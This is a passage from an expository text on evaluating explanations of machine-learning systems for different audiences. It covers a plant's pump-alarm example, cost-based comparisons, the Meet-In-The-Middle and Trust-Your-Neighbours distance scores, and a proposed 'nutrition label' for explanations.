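A higher score on the same measure can be good for one person and bad for another. Stumpf and colleagues list the auditor's own trust in the system among the most important metrics for auditing. But an explanation that reveals a serious flaw should lower the auditor's trust, so a plant that tried to maximise this trust would favour explanations that conceal flaws.

Another conflict is between the operator's incentives and the plant's costs. Suppose the plant blames operators for wrecked motors but not for lost production. Operators then risk blame only by keeping the motor running, so their safest choice is to stop at every alarm, and even a perfect explanation won't change what they do. An experiment would show a behavioural value of zero, and the developers might blame SHAP when the plant's own rules were the cause. The plant should use its own costs in the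 calculation and make sure that operators aren't penalised for following a sound explanation.

If the plant can afford only one kind of explanation, it can compare their values in thousands of euros. Over 40 alarms, the operator's explanation saves 40 × 3.75 = 150. About 11 of the pumps that operators stop would have real faults, so the engineer's ranking saves 6.6 hours of searching, worth 6.6 if an hour costs 1. The manager's summary is worth 5. The operator's explanation is clearly worth the most. However, this comparison favours whoever makes the most expensive decisions and leaves out anything without a price, such as injuries or legal duties, which need their own minimum requirements.

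The plant often doesn't have to choose. Mestre and colleagues recommend SHAP for every transaction, counterfactuals for disputed ones, and a weekly set of extracted rules for compliance reports. The plant could similarly calculate one attribution for each alarm, show the operator its main points, give the engineer the details, and summarise a year of attributions for the manager.

### Two metrics for engineers and desk staff

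Martin, Liret and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Explainability Methods Intended for Multiple Stakeholders*, tested explanations for two roles in a telecommunications company. Field engineers write notes about their work, and desk staff use the notes to plan the next action, such as ordering a hoist or arranging traffic management. A program recommends an action by finding the most similar past notes. It explains the recommendation with a list of words the notes share and sentences that summarise their similarities and differences.

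Martin and colleagues also proposed two automated scores for these explanations. A program represents each text as a point in space, so that texts with similar vocabulary are close together. Let x be the new note, c the average position of the similar past notes, e the explanation and D the distance between two points:

Meet-In-The-Middle = D((x + c)/2, e)

Trust-Your-Neighbours = D(c, e)

The first score is meant for a reader who needs to understand how the new note relates to the old ones, so the ideal explanation is halfway between the new note and the average of the old ones. The second is meant for a reader who needs to understand what the old notes have in common, so the ideal is their average. For both scores, a smaller distance from the ideal should mean a better explanation. If the new note is at (0, 0), the average of the old ones at (4, 0) and the explanation at (2, 1), the first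 distance is 1 and the second is about 2.2.

Engineers rated the explanation as useful in 15 of 23 interactions (65%), and desk staff reported that it supported their work in 20 of 30 (67%). The percentages are similar, but the two groups applied different standards. Engineers concentrated on the highlighted words and judged whether the explanation followed their own reasoning. Desk staff preferred the sentences and cared about whether the explanation helped them reach the right action. In one case the recommendation was completely wrong, but the explanation still led a member of the desk staff to the correct action.

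The automated scores did not work as intended. Explanations very close to the supposed ideal point tended *not* to be useful, and most of the useful ones were some distance away, possibly because the reader learns nothing new from a sentence that nearly repeats the notes. Martin and colleagues conclude that similarity is relevant to quality but the scores need refinement. This is generous, since a developer choosing explanations by these scores would probably have chosen worse ones. The pattern is also uncertain, because it comes from only 23 interactions, compared by looking at graphs.

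A more basic problem is that Martin and colleagues validated the scores only against the engineers' ratings, although the company had built the system for desk staff. Seven of the engineers' eight negative ratings concerned a wrong recommendation, so the ratings may largely reflect the quality of the program's recommendations rather than its explanations. Nobody did the task without explanations for comparison. If the company had followed the four steps, it would have listed the cost of each wrong action, such as sending a crew without a hoist, and measured how often desk staff chose correctly with and without the explanation.

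The desk staff also suspected that the company was using the system to audit their work, which made them less willing to engage with it. Letting users correct the explanations made the suspicion worse, although several engineers said this feature made them more comfortable with the system. A plant that recorded how often operators followed each explanation could get the same reaction. Operators who feel watched may follow explanations they don't believe, so the measured behavioural value would partly reflect the monitoring.

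### A nutrition label for explanations

Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, reject a single score. They propose a label, similar to the nutrition label on food, that would list an explanation's intended purpose and separate values for interpretability, accuracy, elaborateness (depth of detail) and faithfulness. For example, it might show that the method describes the model faithfully 85 percent of the time.

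They illustrate the need with a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know that it was trying to save a life, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage. A table in the paper sets out what each audience should get:

| Audience | Purpose | What the detail should cover | Faithfulness |
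|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Debugging | Process and data | High |
| Users | Interaction | Features of the decision and the subject | Medium |
| People affected by the decision | Confidence | Goals and risks | Low |
| Regulators | Responsibility | Developers' decisions and audit trails | High |

The label avoids the problem of weights because it never adds the scores together. An engineer can look at faithfulness and an operator at interpretability. But the label doesn't show which values are good enough for a given purpose, so readers have to know that already. An operator who reads "85 percent faithful" can't tell whether that is enough to keep a pump running. It would be enough in the earlier example, where up to 30 percent of the labels could be wrong before the explanation lost its value, but it might not be for a more expensive motor.

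The low faithfulness for people affected by a decision is hard to defend, because they usually have the least ability to check an explanation. The same paper also warns against systems that people trust but are not trustworthy, and an explanation designed to give confidence without being faithful would fit that description. Low elaborateness would have been a better choice for this audience, since a simpler explanation can leave out details without misrepresenting the model.

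Gilpin and colleagues did not test the label on any of the four audiences. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) had earlier proposed a longer sheet that covers functional, operational and usability requirements. It also describes how some of these requirements conflict, for example when an explanation that works with any model is less faithful to a particular model. The longer sheet is harder to read than a short label but more useful to a developer choosing between methods.

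The most useful label for the plant would describe a tested use instead of general properties. The operator's version might list the explanation's purpose (deciding whether to stop this type of pump), its error rate (10 percent of alarms sorted into the wrong group), and the savings per alarm (2,250 euros for newcomers and nothing for veterans). It should also give the number of real failures behind these figures, because an estimate based on nine failures is much less reliable than one based on nine hundred.
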